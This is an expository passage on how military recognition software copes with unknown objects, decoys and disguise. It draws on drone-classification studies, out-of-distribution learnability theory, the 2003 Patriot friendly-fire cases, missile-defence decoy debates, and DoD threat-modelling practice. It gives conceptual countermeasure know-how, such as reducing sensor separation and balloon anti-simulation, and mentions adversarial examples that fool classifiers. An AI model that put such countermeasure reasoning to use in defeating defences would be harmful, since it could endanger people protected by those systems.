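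Kulhandjian and Aslanyan (2026), in *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification via 5G Micro-Doppler*, simulated a radar that uses the echoes of mobile-phone signals to recognise drones by their rotors. They modelled five types of drone and a bird. In the first test they left a racing drone out of the training data. In the second they also left out a six-rotor DJI Matrice 600, and in the third a fixed-wing drone as well. A generator supplied artificial training examples that obeyed the physics of rotating blades.

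The paper's main result is that the software can sort unknown drones into separate types. It scored 0.92 with two unknown types, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. But the software has to detect that a drone is unknown before it can sort it, and its AUROC for detection, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.245 with one unknown type, 0.489 with two and 0.564 with three. At 0.245, the software rated a racing drone, the one unknown type, as more familiar than a randomly chosen known object about three times out of four. A separate experiment with the same two unknown types gave 0.557 instead of 0.489, so the figures vary considerably between runs, but none is much better than chance.

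The method had also been pre-trained on artificial drones similar to these. They had up to six rotors, with blades of 5 to 25 centimetres turning 50 to 300 times a second, and the racing drone and the Matrice both fall inside those ranges. Kulhandjian and Aslanyan had therefore made a threat assumption about what an unknown drone could look like, and tested the software on drones that satisfied it.

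Gao and colleagues used real recordings, though of radio transmissions rather than radar echoes. They had 20 known classes, one of which was background noise, and five unknown ones: the DJI Phantom 3 drone and four remote controllers. The network identified 95.12 per cent of the known signals correctly and rejected 96.08 per cent of the unknowns. Both results came after a cleaning step that removes stretches of recording with little signal. Without that step, the network still identified 94.6 per cent of the known signals but rejected only 65.04 per cent of the unknowns. A developer who checked only the known classes would not have noticed the drop in rejections. The recordings were also favourable, since Gao and colleagues left out those made at medium and long distances, where some signals were very weak or missing.

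In the same test, a competing method called S3R rejected almost every unknown signal, but its accuracy on known classes was only 90.86 per cent, and below 80 per cent for three of the drones.

The unknowns in Gao and colleagues' test were commercial products, some of them closely related to known ones, as the Phantom 3 is to the Phantom 4 Pro. This resembles an enemy introducing a new version of an old weapon for reasons other than fooling the software. None of the three experiments tested an object designed to pass as a known one.

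### How the number of unknowns changes the errors

Suppose the software accepts 95 per cent of known objects and rejects 80 per cent of unknown ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 objects when the number of unknowns among them changes.

| Unknown objects among 1,000 | Unknowns wrongly accepted | Unknowns rejected | Known objects wrongly rejected | Share of rejected objects that really are unknown |
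|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 8 | about 50 | 14% |
| 100 | 20 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 500 | 100 | 400 | 25 | 94% |

Every row assumes the same software with the same two rates. With 10 unknowns, the software wrongly accepts two, and an operator who checks the rejected objects will find that six out of seven are ordinary. With 500 unknowns, it wrongly accepts 100, about one in six of all the objects it accepts. The second situation could arise on the first day of a war if the enemy has kept a new weapon in reserve, and nobody could predict it from peacetime records.

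The 80 per cent rate is also an average over the unknown objects in the test, so it does not hold if the enemy builds only objects of a kind that the software accepts.

### A limit on learning to detect unknowns

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that no learning method can be relied on to reject every possible kind of unknown object. In their set-up, the method receives examples of the known classes only. The resulting classifier is then applied to a mixture of known and unknown objects in a proportion that nobody knows beforehand. The problem is *learnable* if, as the number of examples grows, one method's average error approaches the lowest that any available classifier could achieve. The method must do this at a guaranteed rate for every combination of known and unknown objects under consideration.

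If every combination is allowed, the problem is not learnable, except in the trivial case where the available classifiers all separate known from unknown objects in the same way. This is because a new missile, for example, can produce the same signature as an old one. To make the fewest errors, the software should call every object with that signature known if one in a hundred is new, but unknown if 99 in a hundred are. The training examples contain no new missiles, so collecting more of them will never show which answer is better.

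Fang and colleagues then assume that known and unknown objects never produce the same measurement. The problem is still not learnable if three conditions hold together:

- for every possible measurement, at least one available classifier would call it unknown;
- the classifiers have limited complexity, in the technical sense of a finite *VC dimension*;
- there is no limit to how many different measurements a classifier may accept as known.

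Limiting a classifier's complexity, which is normally enough to make learning from examples work, is not enough here. Unknown objects may lie in any of the gaps between the examples, and a classifier of limited complexity cannot draw a boundary around every gap.

For a standard type of neural network, Fang and colleagues show that the problem without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible measurements is finite. A digital sensor formally meets this condition, but there are more than 10³⁹⁰⁰⁰ possible images of 128 by 128 pixels with 256 brightness levels. A guarantee that the error eventually falls is therefore of little use to someone with a few thousand images.

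The theorems do not rule out success against a restricted set of unknowns. According to Fang and colleagues, software can learn to reject images that clearly differ from the known ones in both content and style, but "we should not expect a universally working algorithm". A weapon system that relied on this result would need a threat assumption in K that new enemy weapons will look clearly different from old ones, and the enemy has a reason to make that assumption false.

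*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) later proved similar limits for methods judged by AUROC instead of error rate. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) found that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker definition, *non-uniform* learnability. Broadly, this definition allows the number of examples needed to differ from case to case instead of requiring one number that is enough for all. This improves the theory but may not help a defender much, because a defender who doesn't know which case applies cannot calculate how many examples to collect.

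### Firing, holding fire or asking an operator

After the software has answered "unknown", the system still has to do something about the object. Let *p* be the probability that the object is hostile, *M* the loss if a hostile object gets through, and *F* the loss if the system shoots down a friendly one. Holding fire costs *p* × *M* on average. Firing costs (1 − *p*) × *F*, if for simplicity every shot hits and interceptors are free. Firing is therefore the better choice when

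*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If commanders consider the loss of a friendly aircraft ten times as bad as a missile hit, *p* has to exceed 91 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if they consider the two equally bad.

The table above shows how the decision to fire depends on *p*. Suppose that all the unknown objects in it are hostile and all the known ones are friendly. With 10 unknown objects, only 14 per cent of the rejected objects are hostile, so the system should hold fire under either valuation. With 500, the share is 94 per cent and the system should fire. A designer who has to choose a fixed response to "unknown" must therefore assume how many new weapons the enemy will use.

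An unidentified object falling steeply towards a city is much more likely to be hostile than one flying level along an air corridor, and the software can calculate where a falling object will land without knowing its type. Designers can therefore set different responses for different kinds of track. They also have to allow for the limited supply of interceptors, since a battery that fires at every unknown object may have none left for a missile it does recognise.

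Asking an operator to decide avoids a fixed rule but takes time. If the operator needs 15 seconds, a missile flying at 1,200 metres per second travels 18 kilometres while the system waits. The operator also needs information that the software has not already used, such as flight plans, radio contact with the aircraft or data from another radar. Operators who see only a symbol repeating the software's conclusion can do little with it, whatever authority official rules give them.

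### The Patriot friendly-fire cases of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries misidentified friendly aircraft in three incidents. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that the batteries shot down a British and an American fighter, killing three airmen, and tracked a second American fighter, whose pilot responded by bombing a radar. The batteries also appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles.

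The British aircraft was a Tornado GR4A, serial number ZG710. According to The Register (2004), it was returning to Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait at 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March, which was still 22 March in Britain. Lieutenant Nathan White was flying the American aircraft, an F/A-18C, back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk when Patriot shot it down on 2 April.

The public findings on the Tornado are more useful for software because the British inquiry examined how Patriot defined its targets. The defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) reported in a written statement to Parliament that the battery had misidentified the Tornado as a hostile anti-radiation missile and fired under its self-defence rules. An *anti-radiation missile* homes in on radar transmissions, so the battery would have been the target. Caplin listed several contributing factors, including "wide classification criteria" for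 such missiles in the Patriot system.

Designers would choose wide criteria because the battery may lose its radar and its crew if the software misses an anti-radiation missile. If they don't know exactly how fast the enemy's missiles fly or how steeply they dive, they can allow for a broad range of speeds and angles. But a broad enough range will also include some fast jets descending towards an airfield. As with the speed threshold, assuming less about enemy missiles leaves a smaller margin between the criteria and the way friendly aircraft fly.

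Open-set recognition would not by itself have solved this problem. The software labels an object "unknown" only if it meets the criteria for no known class. A broad hostile class therefore has the same effect as deciding in advance to treat any unfamiliar object that meets its criteria as an enemy. The Tornado, though, was a familiar aircraft, since it belonged to an allied air force operating in the same area.

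The failure of the aircraft's identification equipment also contributed. Patriot sends out a coded IFF ("identification friend or foe") signal, and a friendly aircraft should reply automatically. The Tornado did not reply. FlightGlobal (2004) reports that investigators suspected a power failure in its IFF equipment, which had seemed to the crew to be working normally. According to a US military news story, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the American investigators believed that the IFF failure led to the misidentification. That explanation is incomplete, because a missing reply only leaves open whether an object is friendly. To be mistaken for a missile, the Tornado also had to fit the criteria for one.

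An invented example shows how the two faults combine. Suppose friendly aircraft make 20,000 flights past a battery, one flight in 100 fits the missile criteria at some point, and IFF fails on one flight in 100. If the two are independent, about two flights will look like a missile and give no reply. Making either the criteria ten times as selective or IFF ten times as reliable cuts this to 0.2. But narrower criteria may also miss a real missile, a risk that better IFF does not add.

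Training and procedure were also at fault. The UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry lists the rules of engagement for anti-radiation missiles, the firing doctrine and crew training, the battery's IFF procedures, and the fact that the battery was operating on its own. The inquiry board thought a better picture of the wider situation would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as friendly. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) adds that Patriot officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

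The Tornado case also shows the limits of asking an operator to decide. The crew chose to fire, and the American investigators found that they had followed existing procedures. But Patriot shows its computers' conclusions as icons on a screen, as MIT Technology Review describes, and this crew had little other information. They believed a missile was coming at them, so they had little time to question the software's answer.

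In January 2005, the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, published a summary of its report on Patriot's performance. According to SpaceNews, the board found that the systems had too much autonomy and that their operators should have had a larger part in choosing targets. (Here "autonomy" means acting with little human involvement, whereas the British inquiry used "autonomous" for a battery working without links to others.) The board also criticised the identification systems and the failure to combine Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board's remark that the problem behind the incidents was "not exactly a surprise", and the board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

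A narrower definition would probably have suited this war better. The physicist Theodore Postol argued in the Los Angeles Times article *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, published in April 2003 before the inquiries had reported, that with Iraq's air force grounded "there's no reason ever to fire at an airplane". The grounding also made anti-radiation missiles less likely, because aircraft usually launch them. The Army could have limited the criteria to missiles that Iraq was thought to have, or required stronger evidence before the software classified an object as an anti-radiation missile. Either change would have made Patriot more dependent on intelligence about Iraq. If Iraq had secretly acquired a slower, ground-launched missile, the narrower criteria might have missed it.

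## Decoys and deliberate disguise

The unknown objects in the open-set experiments were not designed to deceive the software, but in war an enemy may release decoys that resemble a real weapon or disguise the weapon itself. Software can distinguish real objects from false ones only if it can measure a feature, such as brightness or size, that differs between them. An enemy who knows which feature the software uses will try to remove the difference.

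### How separation limits accuracy

Suppose the software measures each object's infrared brightness. Warheads average 100 units and decoys 70, and the readings for each are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. The averages are three standard deviations apart, so the *separation*, *d*, is 3.

If an object is equally likely to be a warhead or a decoy, the best rule is a threshold halfway between the averages, at 85. Above 85 a warhead is the likelier source of the reading, and below 85 a decoy is. The software makes a mistake when a reading falls more than 15 units, or *d*/2 standard deviations, from its own average in the wrong direction. The lowest achievable error is therefore

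error = Φ(−*d*/2)

where Φ(−*d*/2) is the share of a normal curve that lies more than *d*/2 standard deviations below its average. For *d* = 3 this is 6.7 per cent. The limit applies to any program that has only this measurement to work with, so replacing the threshold with a neural network would not help.

In a real attack, one warhead might arrive with many decoys, and missing the warhead would be far worse than wasting an interceptor, so commanders would want a lower threshold. If they accept a 1 per cent risk that the software dismisses the warhead, the threshold in the example drops to about 77, and a quarter of the decoys read above it. The last column of the table gives the result for a warhead with 20 decoys.

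| Separation *d* | Lowest error, warhead and decoy equally likely | Decoys out of 20 that the software must treat as possible warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.3% | 1 |
| 3 | 6.7% | 5 |
| 2 | 15.9% | 13 |
| 1 | 30.9% | 18 |
| 0 | 50% | 20 |

The enemy can reduce *d* by changing the decoys or the warhead. Raising the decoys' average brightness from 70 to 90 cuts *d* from 3 to 1, and so does lowering the warhead's from 100 to 80. If the enemy changes the warhead, even accurate intelligence about its normal appearance will mislead the software. The enemy can also make objects of the same kind vary more. If the standard deviation of both kinds grows from 10 to 30, *d* falls to 1 even though the averages stay the same.

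### Light decoys in space

The longest-running public argument about decoys concerns intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which have ranges above 5,500 kilometres. The United States tries to intercept their warheads in the *midcourse* phase, when they coast through space after the missile's rocket has burned out. An interceptor rocket releases a *kill vehicle*, which has to find the warhead and collide with it.

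In *Countermeasures* (2000), Sessler, Cornwall and nine other physicists and engineers, brought together by the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, assessed the missile defense system that the United States was then planning. They concluded that any country able to deploy a long-range missile could also deploy countermeasures that would defeat the system. One was to hide the warhead in a balloon and release it among empty balloons. This is called *anti-simulation* because it makes the warhead look like a decoy instead of making a decoy look like the warhead.

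The argument rests mainly on the fact that light and heavy objects of the same size and shape follow the same path in space, where there is no air to slow the light ones more. The software therefore cannot tell them apart by their motion. Shape does not help the kill vehicle much either. According to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), its infrared sensor first detects the objects as points of light about a minute before the collision and cannot make out their shapes until the last few seconds.

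The software has to deal with more than one object even if the enemy uses no decoys. In a 2010 report, JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, defined discrimination as separating warheads from everything that travels with them, including spent rocket stages and fuel tanks. The Federation of American Scientists published an account of the report's unclassified summary.

The American Physical Society applied the argument to the present system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), and to a North Korean attack with one missile or ten. GMD has 44 interceptors, and the operators would fire four or five at each object that might be a warhead. By the table's figures, a single missile with 20 decoys and a separation of 3 would leave about six possible warheads and use up 24 to 30 interceptors. With a separation of 2, there would be about 14 possible warheads, and the operators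 would need at least 56 interceptors, more than GMD has, so even imperfect decoys could exhaust the defence.

The two studies, published 25 years apart, are not fully independent. Steve Fetter co-wrote the 2025 report and also worked on the 2000 study, which the 2025 report cites for the claim that balloons can imitate a warhead's radar, infrared and visible signatures.

### Several sensors and the effect of air

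The defender can try to increase the separation by measuring more than one feature. If the measurements are independent, the combined separation is

*d* = √(*d*₁² + *d*₂² + …)

With a separation of 2 on radar and 1.5 in infrared, the combined value is 2.5. The lowest possible error is then 10.6 per cent, compared with 15.9 for radar alone and 22.7 for infrared alone. Repeated looks can also help, because averaging reduces measurement noise, but they do not reduce real differences among the warheads or among the decoys. If the enemy has reduced every separate *d* to zero, adding more sensors leaves the combined value at zero.

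A committee of the US National Academies recommended in 2012 that radars and infrared sensors observe the objects together for long periods and keep sending data to the kill vehicle in flight. It wanted the radars to work in the *X band*, where short wavelengths show fine detail. The American Physical Society reports that the Pentagon chose smaller improvements to GMD instead. These included a large discrimination radar in Alaska, which shows less detail because it works at a longer wavelength. The existing kill vehicles can receive only limited data from other sensors after launch, though the next design should be able to receive more.

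It is better still to measure a feature that the enemy cannot imitate cheaply. Mass is one, and the atmosphere reveals it. Air slows a falling object at the rate

*a* = ρ × *v*² × *C* × *A* / (2*m*)

where ρ is the density of the air, *v* the speed, *C* a number that depends on the shape, *A* the frontal area and *m* the mass. A decoy with the warhead's size and shape but a hundredth of its mass slows down a hundred times as strongly. To prevent this, the enemy has to make the decoy heavier, and a decoy as heavy as the warhead takes up room on the missile that could have gone to a second warhead. The American Physical Society accepts that lightweight decoys cannot fool interceptors that work inside the atmosphere, such as Patriot's.

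Waiting for the air to separate the objects leaves little time to intercept the warhead. An ICBM's warhead meets noticeable air at an altitude of about 100 kilometres and lands less than a minute later, so the interceptors have to be based very close to whatever they protect. A country as large as the United States would need many sites. Sessler and colleagues also considered launching the long-range interceptors early and choosing the target only when the air began to separate the balloons. They concluded that this would be too late for the planned system.

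### What an opponent can build

Uzi Rubin, who had headed Israel's missile-defence organisation, circulated a critique of the 2000 study that summer. Dietz, Fetter and colleagues, who wrote the study, quoted and answered it in *Response to Uzi Rubin's "Comments on the UCS Report on Countermeasures"* (2000). Rubin objected to the study's assumptions about the two sides. He did not dispute its calculations, and called the key results he had checked "entirely correct if somewhat conservative".

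Rubin thought the study put a poor country "in the league of a superpower" in countermeasures. He thought the devices were easy to think of but hard to build and fit to a crude missile. He also thought the study let the attacker keep inventing while the defence stayed the same. He expected American designers to learn of new decoys from intelligence or from watching flight tests, and to improve the system in response.

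Dietz and colleagues replied that a country with a nuclear-armed ICBM must already have engineers who can solve problems of this difficulty. They also relied on a 1999 estimate by the US intelligence agencies that new missile states would have simple countermeasures ready by the time they flight-tested their missiles. They thought Rubin was too optimistic about intelligence. The United States tests its defences fairly openly over many years, so an attacker can design decoys for the particular sensors it will face. The attacker can test some of its own devices on the ground, where nobody sees them. If the United States did find out, it would need years to change its hardware, and the attacker could prepare a response in that time.

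The two sides agreed on the physics but disagreed about K, the first section's term for assumptions about the world. One of the panel's members explained the method in the Nautilus Institute's *Countermeasures to the Proposed US National Missile Defense System*. Since an opponent may develop weapons unobserved, analysts have to ask what it is capable of developing. This is a sensible way to set a requirement, but it can't establish what a particular country has built or whether its devices would work. The American Physical Society notes that the details of North Korea's countermeasures are not public. It also gives Rubin some support on flight tests, because an attacker might need them to be sure that lookalike decoys would work, though probably not for balloons that hide the warhead.

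Because the defender has so few interceptors, a separation of 2 would be low enough for the attacker. Rubin's doubts about engineering would matter more if the attacker needed a separation close to zero.

### The sensor test of June 1997

The best public record of how discrimination software works comes from Integrated Flight Test 1A (IFT-1A), an early test for the American system. A rocket carried a Boeing infrared sensor into space to observe a mock warhead and eight decoys, some of them balloons and others light replicas of the warhead. The test did not include an interception attempt. After the flight, Boeing processed the signals and its subcontractor TRW ran them through discrimination software on the ground.

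GAO, which had investigated the Dhahran failure ten years earlier, published two reports on the test on the same day, both titled *Missile Defense* (2002). One, written for Representative Edward Markey, dealt with allegations by Theodore Postol, the physicist who later criticised Patriot's friendly-fire record. He alleged that the contractors had tampered with the data and that nothing in the infrared signals distinguished the mock warhead from the decoys. The other dealt with a lawsuit by Nira Schwartz, an engineer TRW had dismissed in 1996. She alleged that TRW had misled the government about its software.

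TRW's engineers had prepared *reference data*, which predicted the signal each object would produce at each moment of the flight. The software reduced every measured signal to a few features, compared these with the predicted features and ranked the objects by how likely each was to be the mock warhead. TRW reported that the software ranked the mock warhead first.

The software therefore depended on both a real difference between the objects and an accurate prediction of it. Mike Munn, a former chief scientist for missile defence at Lockheed, told GAO that a warhead and decoys probably do differ in infrared, but that engineers may not be able to predict how. In the brightness example, if the reference data put both averages 10 units too high, the software will set its threshold at 95 instead of 85 and dismiss 31 per cent of the warheads, although the separation is still 3.

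#### The data that TRW left out

The test TRW reported in August 1997 used only about a third of the signals the sensor had collected. Boeing and TRW disclosed this in writing in April 1998. They and the project office said they had discussed it in August 1997, but none could show GAO a record of the conversation.

Most of the omitted signals came from early in the flight. The sensor's cooling system had not worked properly, and its temperature was fluctuating. Gaps in the signal would have made the software drop every object and start again. The omission is understandable for an experimental sensor, but it means TRW did not test the software on the part of the flight where the data were worst.

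TRW left out the last few seconds of data, and accounts of the reason differ. Schwartz alleged that TRW omitted them because the software chose a decoy there. One group of reviewers believed that the objects had begun to leave the sensor's view, but GAO found that TRW had stopped its analysis several seconds before that happened. Boeing said the images had blurred as the sensor flew past, but GAO could not confirm that this applied to all the missing data. When TRW later analysed a few more seconds, one decoy rose in the ranking, though the mock warhead stayed first. GAO could not determine whether the decoy would have overtaken it in the remaining data.

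By December 1997 TRW had changed the model that generated the reference data, and with the new data the mock warhead's ranking improved. Engineers have good reason to correct a prediction after seeing a real flight, but a correction made when they already know the answer still needs to be tested on another flight.

#### What the reviewers could establish

Two groups examined TRW's software for the government. Nichols Research Corporation, a contractor that advised the project office, tested it on simulated warheads and decoys and found that it met Boeing's requirements in nearly all cases. But Nichols had given the software perfect knowledge of the features that each simulated object would display. According to GAO, Nichols said that the software had succeeded because the simulated threat was fairly simple, and that the software was "highly dependent on prior knowledge about the threat".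 Nichols had also planned to use the flight data but lacked the resources.

The second group, the Phase One Engineering Team, was made up of scientists from government-funded research centres. It reproduced the main functions of the software and obtained essentially the same results as TRW. It judged the software well designed, despite some weaknesses, and expected it to succeed in a later test if the objects "deployed as expected". However, the team used TRW's own reference data and signals that Boeing and TRW had already processed, again about a third of the total, without checking either.

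GAO concluded that neither review had proved or disproved TRW's claim. The Justice Department had relied mainly on these reviews when it decided in 1999 not to join Schwartz's lawsuit. The Los Angeles Times' *Antimissile Test Report Faulted* reported that GAO found no fraud but that GAO criticised the contractors for vague and favourable wording. The contractors had called the test a "success" and the sensor's performance "excellent" even though the sensor had overheated and reported many objects that weren't there. The Pentagon and the contractors called GAO's study irrelevant because the government had since chosen a different kill vehicle.

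That choice settled who would build the kill vehicle, but no later flight resolved the question about TRW's software. The next three tests, in 1999 and 2000, used a Raytheon kill vehicle and only two objects, the mock warhead and one large balloon, although the program had originally planned to use nine objects in the first two. Postol suspected that the program office wanted to hide a weakness. Officials told GAO that they had followed the advice of an expert panel, which thought the program should first show that it could hit a warhead at all. The panel's reasoning was sound for a first test of steering, but following it left the ability to tell a warhead from decoys almost untested.

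The contractors' advice shows how closely the software was tied to the expected objects. Raytheon wanted to keep all nine, partly because a different set would require changes to its software. Boeing and TRW wanted four, partly because decoys might not behave as planned. In IFT-1A, one balloon had only partly inflated and one replica had moved unexpectedly. American engineers had built these decoys, so the faults support Rubin's point that decoys are hard to get right. But a faulty decoy looks different from its reference data, so the attacker's mistakes may confuse the software too.

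### What the Missile Defense Agency has claimed and tested

The American Physical Society first published its study in 2022. The Missile Defense Agency, which develops the American system, disputed the study's conclusions. According to Breaking Defense's *No US missile defense system proven capable against realistic ICBM threats* (2022), the agency pointed to a favourable report by the Pentagon's testing office, praise from senior officers and recent successful tests.

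The revised study of 2025 quotes a later judgement by the same testing office that GMD, with all its planned sensors and control systems, has demonstrated that it can defend the United States against "a small number of ballistic missile threats employing simple countermeasures" with ranges above 3,000 kilometres. That judgement covers only simple countermeasures, and its range threshold includes missiles with much shorter ranges than an ICBM. The American Physical Society agrees that the full system may offer some protection against the simplest threats, so the two sides are closer on this point than their public quarrel suggests. They differ more on how likely an enemy is to use only simple countermeasures.

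The tests support the narrow version of the claim. GMD had hit its target in 11 of 20 attempts since 1999, though the statistical significance of that record depends on more than decoys. Only two of the tests used an ICBM-range target. When a test included decoys, the designers made them much brighter or much dimmer than the mock warhead and programmed the difference into the interceptor beforehand. In every successful test, they also chose a time when the sun would light the target brightly against a dark background.

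With decoys so different from the warhead, discrimination errors should be very rare. At a separation of 10, the formula gives fewer than one error in a million. A successful intercept in such a test is good evidence about the kill vehicle's steering and sensor, but weak evidence about performance at a separation of 1 or 2. As of 2021, no GMD flight test had included complex countermeasures.

Science News' *Trump's 'Golden Dome' plan has a major obstacle* reports that President Trump announced in May 2025 that a much larger system, the Golden Dome, would be working before the end of his term. *The "Golden Dome"*, a 2026 abstract for a meeting of the American Physical Society, states that the United States had previously aimed only to stop a few missiles from a new missile state, and that GMD has yet to demonstrate reliable defence even against a realistic threat of that kind.

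### Decoys and disguise in the war in Ukraine

In 2023 satellite images showed car tyres laid across the wings and bodies of Russian bombers at Engels air base. A NATO official told CNN that the tyres were probably meant to protect the aircraft from drones, but that their effect was unknown. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, explained the tyres by saying that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft from above when it has tyres on its wings.

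Moore gave no test results for her remark about the tyres' effect on recognition models, and the remark does not establish why Russian crews laid them. No public evidence shows that a missile or drone missed a bomber because of the tyres. The explanation is still plausible, because a network trained on pictures of bare wings has no examples of wings covered with tyres. When Ukrainian drones attacked several Russian air bases in June 2025, footage showed tyres on some of the bombers they struck. These strikes do not refute Moore, because human pilots guided the drones by video and a person can easily recognise a bomber with tyres on it.

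Ukraine has used dummy weapons to draw fire. The Washington Post reported in August 2022 that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had attracted at least ten Russian cruise missiles, according to a senior Ukrainian official. The figure came from the side that built the dummies. Russian drone crews were reportedly finding the targets and passing on their positions, so even if the figure is right, it does not show that the dummies deceived recognition software.

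Russia sends unarmed drones along with armed ones. The Associated Press reported in November 2024 that decoys made up more than half of the drones then attacking Ukraine. They are apparently meant to make the defenders use ammunition and attention on harmless targets, much as balloons would use up interceptors in space. There is no public information on how the decoys affect Ukrainian software, and a crew may have to shoot at a suspected decoy in case it is armed. Better decoys have also been suggested as a reason for some of the Iskander missiles' success, but public data is lacking there too.

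### Patterns that mislead trained classifiers

Covering a bomber with tyres is a different kind of disguise from making warheads and decoys give the same readings. An enemy who makes the readings identical reduces *d* to zero, and no program can then tell warheads from decoys using those readings, however many examples it is trained on. A person can still recognise a bomber under tyres, so the image still contains enough information to identify it. If the software fails, it has learned to rely on details that the tyres cover or change, and training it on new examples may fix the problem.

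Researchers can also search for such weaknesses systematically, using a computer to find a small change to an input that makes a trained classifier give the wrong answer, even when the change would hardly affect a human observer. The altered input is called an *adversarial example*. Researchers have shown that this works on physical objects viewed by ordinary cameras. Eykholt and colleagues (2018), for instance, misled road-sign classifiers by putting stickers on real signs.

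The evidence is weaker for radar images. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, reviewed attempts to mislead classifiers by changing the scene around a vehicle instead of altering the digital image. The literature calls these attacks "physical", but Lemeire and colleagues found that all of them, including their own, had been tested only in simulation and never with a real radar in flight. A simulation can show that a classifier has a weakness, but not whether an enemy could exploit it in the field, where the ground, the weather and the radar's position all differ from the model.

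## How threat information reaches the software and is updated

A defender who discovers that an enemy has changed its missiles, decoys or camouflage still has to get that knowledge into the software. In the United States, intelligence analysts, programme managers, modellers and programmers each do part of this work, often in different organisations. At every handover, a threat assumption can go out of date or lose its original caveats.

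### From an intelligence report to a requirement

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and the armed services' intelligence centres write the threat assessments. In a December 2019 report on the Missile Defense Agency (MDA), GAO described two main kinds. Missile-specific assessments give a missile's size, performance and signature. Country assessments draw on a digital library of about 300 *threat modules*. Each module covers one topic, such as air-to-air missiles, and includes projections 20 years ahead. A weapon programme's *Validated Online Lifecycle Threat* report combines the modules relevant to it, and DIA checks that the report agrees with the available intelligence.

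A missile-specific assessment takes months, sometimes a year or longer. Analysts told GAO they could work faster if MDA asked only for the facts it needed, instead of everything about a missile "from tip to tail". MDA officials replied that they might not yet know which facts were essential when they made a request. Engineers cannot list the threat characteristics their software will rely on until they have chosen what it will measure.

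The analysts also had more missiles to assess, as ballistic missile flight tests rose from about 70 in 2005 to nearly 180 in 2016. When GAO investigated, MDA had recently made some design decisions using assessments written between 2014 and 2016. Pentagon policy required new threat modules every two years, but MDA wanted them every year. Two of the intelligence centres said this was unrealistic with the staff they had.

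The Department of Defense's *Acquisition Intelligence* (2020) sets rules for turning assessments into requirements. Programmes must plan for the threat expected at least ten years after a system enters service, so a radar due in 2030 needs a forecast of enemy missiles in 2040. The technical specifications given to bidders must exceed the forecast values. Contracts must also require the contractor to supply technical data, including the software's algorithms, so that the programme can work out what intelligence the system depends on. In the first section's terms, the contractor must therefore disclose part of K along with S.

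### Values that trigger a review

A *critical intelligence parameter* is the level of an enemy capability beyond which it would seriously weaken a weapon system. If the enemy passes that level, the parameter is "breached" and the programme manager must convene a Configuration Steering Board, which reviews changes to requirements and major technical changes. The Department of Defense wants programmes to forecast breaches and fund upgrades before a breach happens.

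The invented battery from the first section shows what a useful parameter would be. A missile at 1,100 metres per second would be slower than the battery's designers assumed, but the threshold would still work because the missile's measured speed would be above it. A manager could instead register 1,050 metres per second, the speed at or below which the threshold has to change, and 800, the speed at or below which no threshold works.

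The Department of the Air Force's *Acquisition Intelligence* (2025) makes the service's intelligence centres responsible for watching these parameters. The centres must review them periodically and report breaches, but continuous monitoring is "resource dependent", and the centres forecast breaches only "as able". The steering board meets once a year unless someone calls an extra meeting.

This arrangement is the closest official practice comes to recording a threat assumption and warning when it no longer holds. However, it covers only values that someone has identified and that analysts can observe. A trained classifier may rely on the brightness of a tank relative to the grass around it, as the MSTAR networks did, and a programme manager is unlikely to register that as a critical parameter.

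### The Missile Defense Agency's threat models

Engineers need more detail than an assessment contains, so MDA builds *threat models*, computer representations of how an enemy missile flies and what sensors would detect. The agency combines the characteristics of selected models into ranges of values and assigns part of these ranges to each weapon system as a design requirement. Engineers also use the models in simulations and tests, and as the basis for the discrimination algorithms that pick out the warhead.

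Using the same models for design and testing can hide wrong predictions like those described earlier for TRW's reference data. If a model makes the warhead too bright, the simulated warhead in the test will also be too bright, so the software will pass the test but reject real warheads.

Pentagon policy assigns DIA to check the models independently for such errors. GAO found that MDA had not obtained DIA's validation for any threat model it had built since 2004.

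The reasons were mostly practical. The intelligence agencies had their own models, but these generally did not work in MDA's simulations, and the agencies lacked the staff to build the many detailed models MDA needed. They could validate MDA's models only if they knew in detail how MDA had made them. MDA officials said this would require analysts to sit beside the modellers, which they considered impractical. JASON, the scientific advisory group, had concluded in 2010 that MDA's engineers and the analysts needed to work together in roughly this way.

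GAO's finding does not mean the models were wrong. MDA based them on intelligence assessments, and the independent test agency could trace them back to those assessments in several ground tests, though in another test it could certify only some of them. Intelligence officials worried that MDA's engineering judgements might make the defence perform well or badly for reasons unrelated to the real threat. GAO also cited a publication by a research centre that supported MDA's modelling. The publication acknowledged pressure on modellers to tailor the threat to what the current design could handle. A modeller who gave in would be fitting K to S.

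GAO now lists all three of its recommendations as implemented. In May 2022, MDA and the intelligence agencies signed a memorandum on building models jointly and set up a permanent Joint Threat Modeling Program. This addresses the main obstacle, since analysts can now follow a model's assumptions as it is built. But GAO's update describes procedures that "will result in" representative models, and does not state how many models DIA has validated.

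DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, gives a less favourable account. Its *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, part of its annual report for the fiscal year to September 2025, repeats a warning the office has given since 2021, that enemies develop missiles faster than the United States develops test targets and detailed threat models. Independent evaluators were accrediting models (formally accepting them for a particular use) at a higher rate than before, but significant gaps remained. For example, there was no accredited model of Patriot, and the models of debris from a successful interception still needed validation. The software has to determine from this debris whether to fire again.

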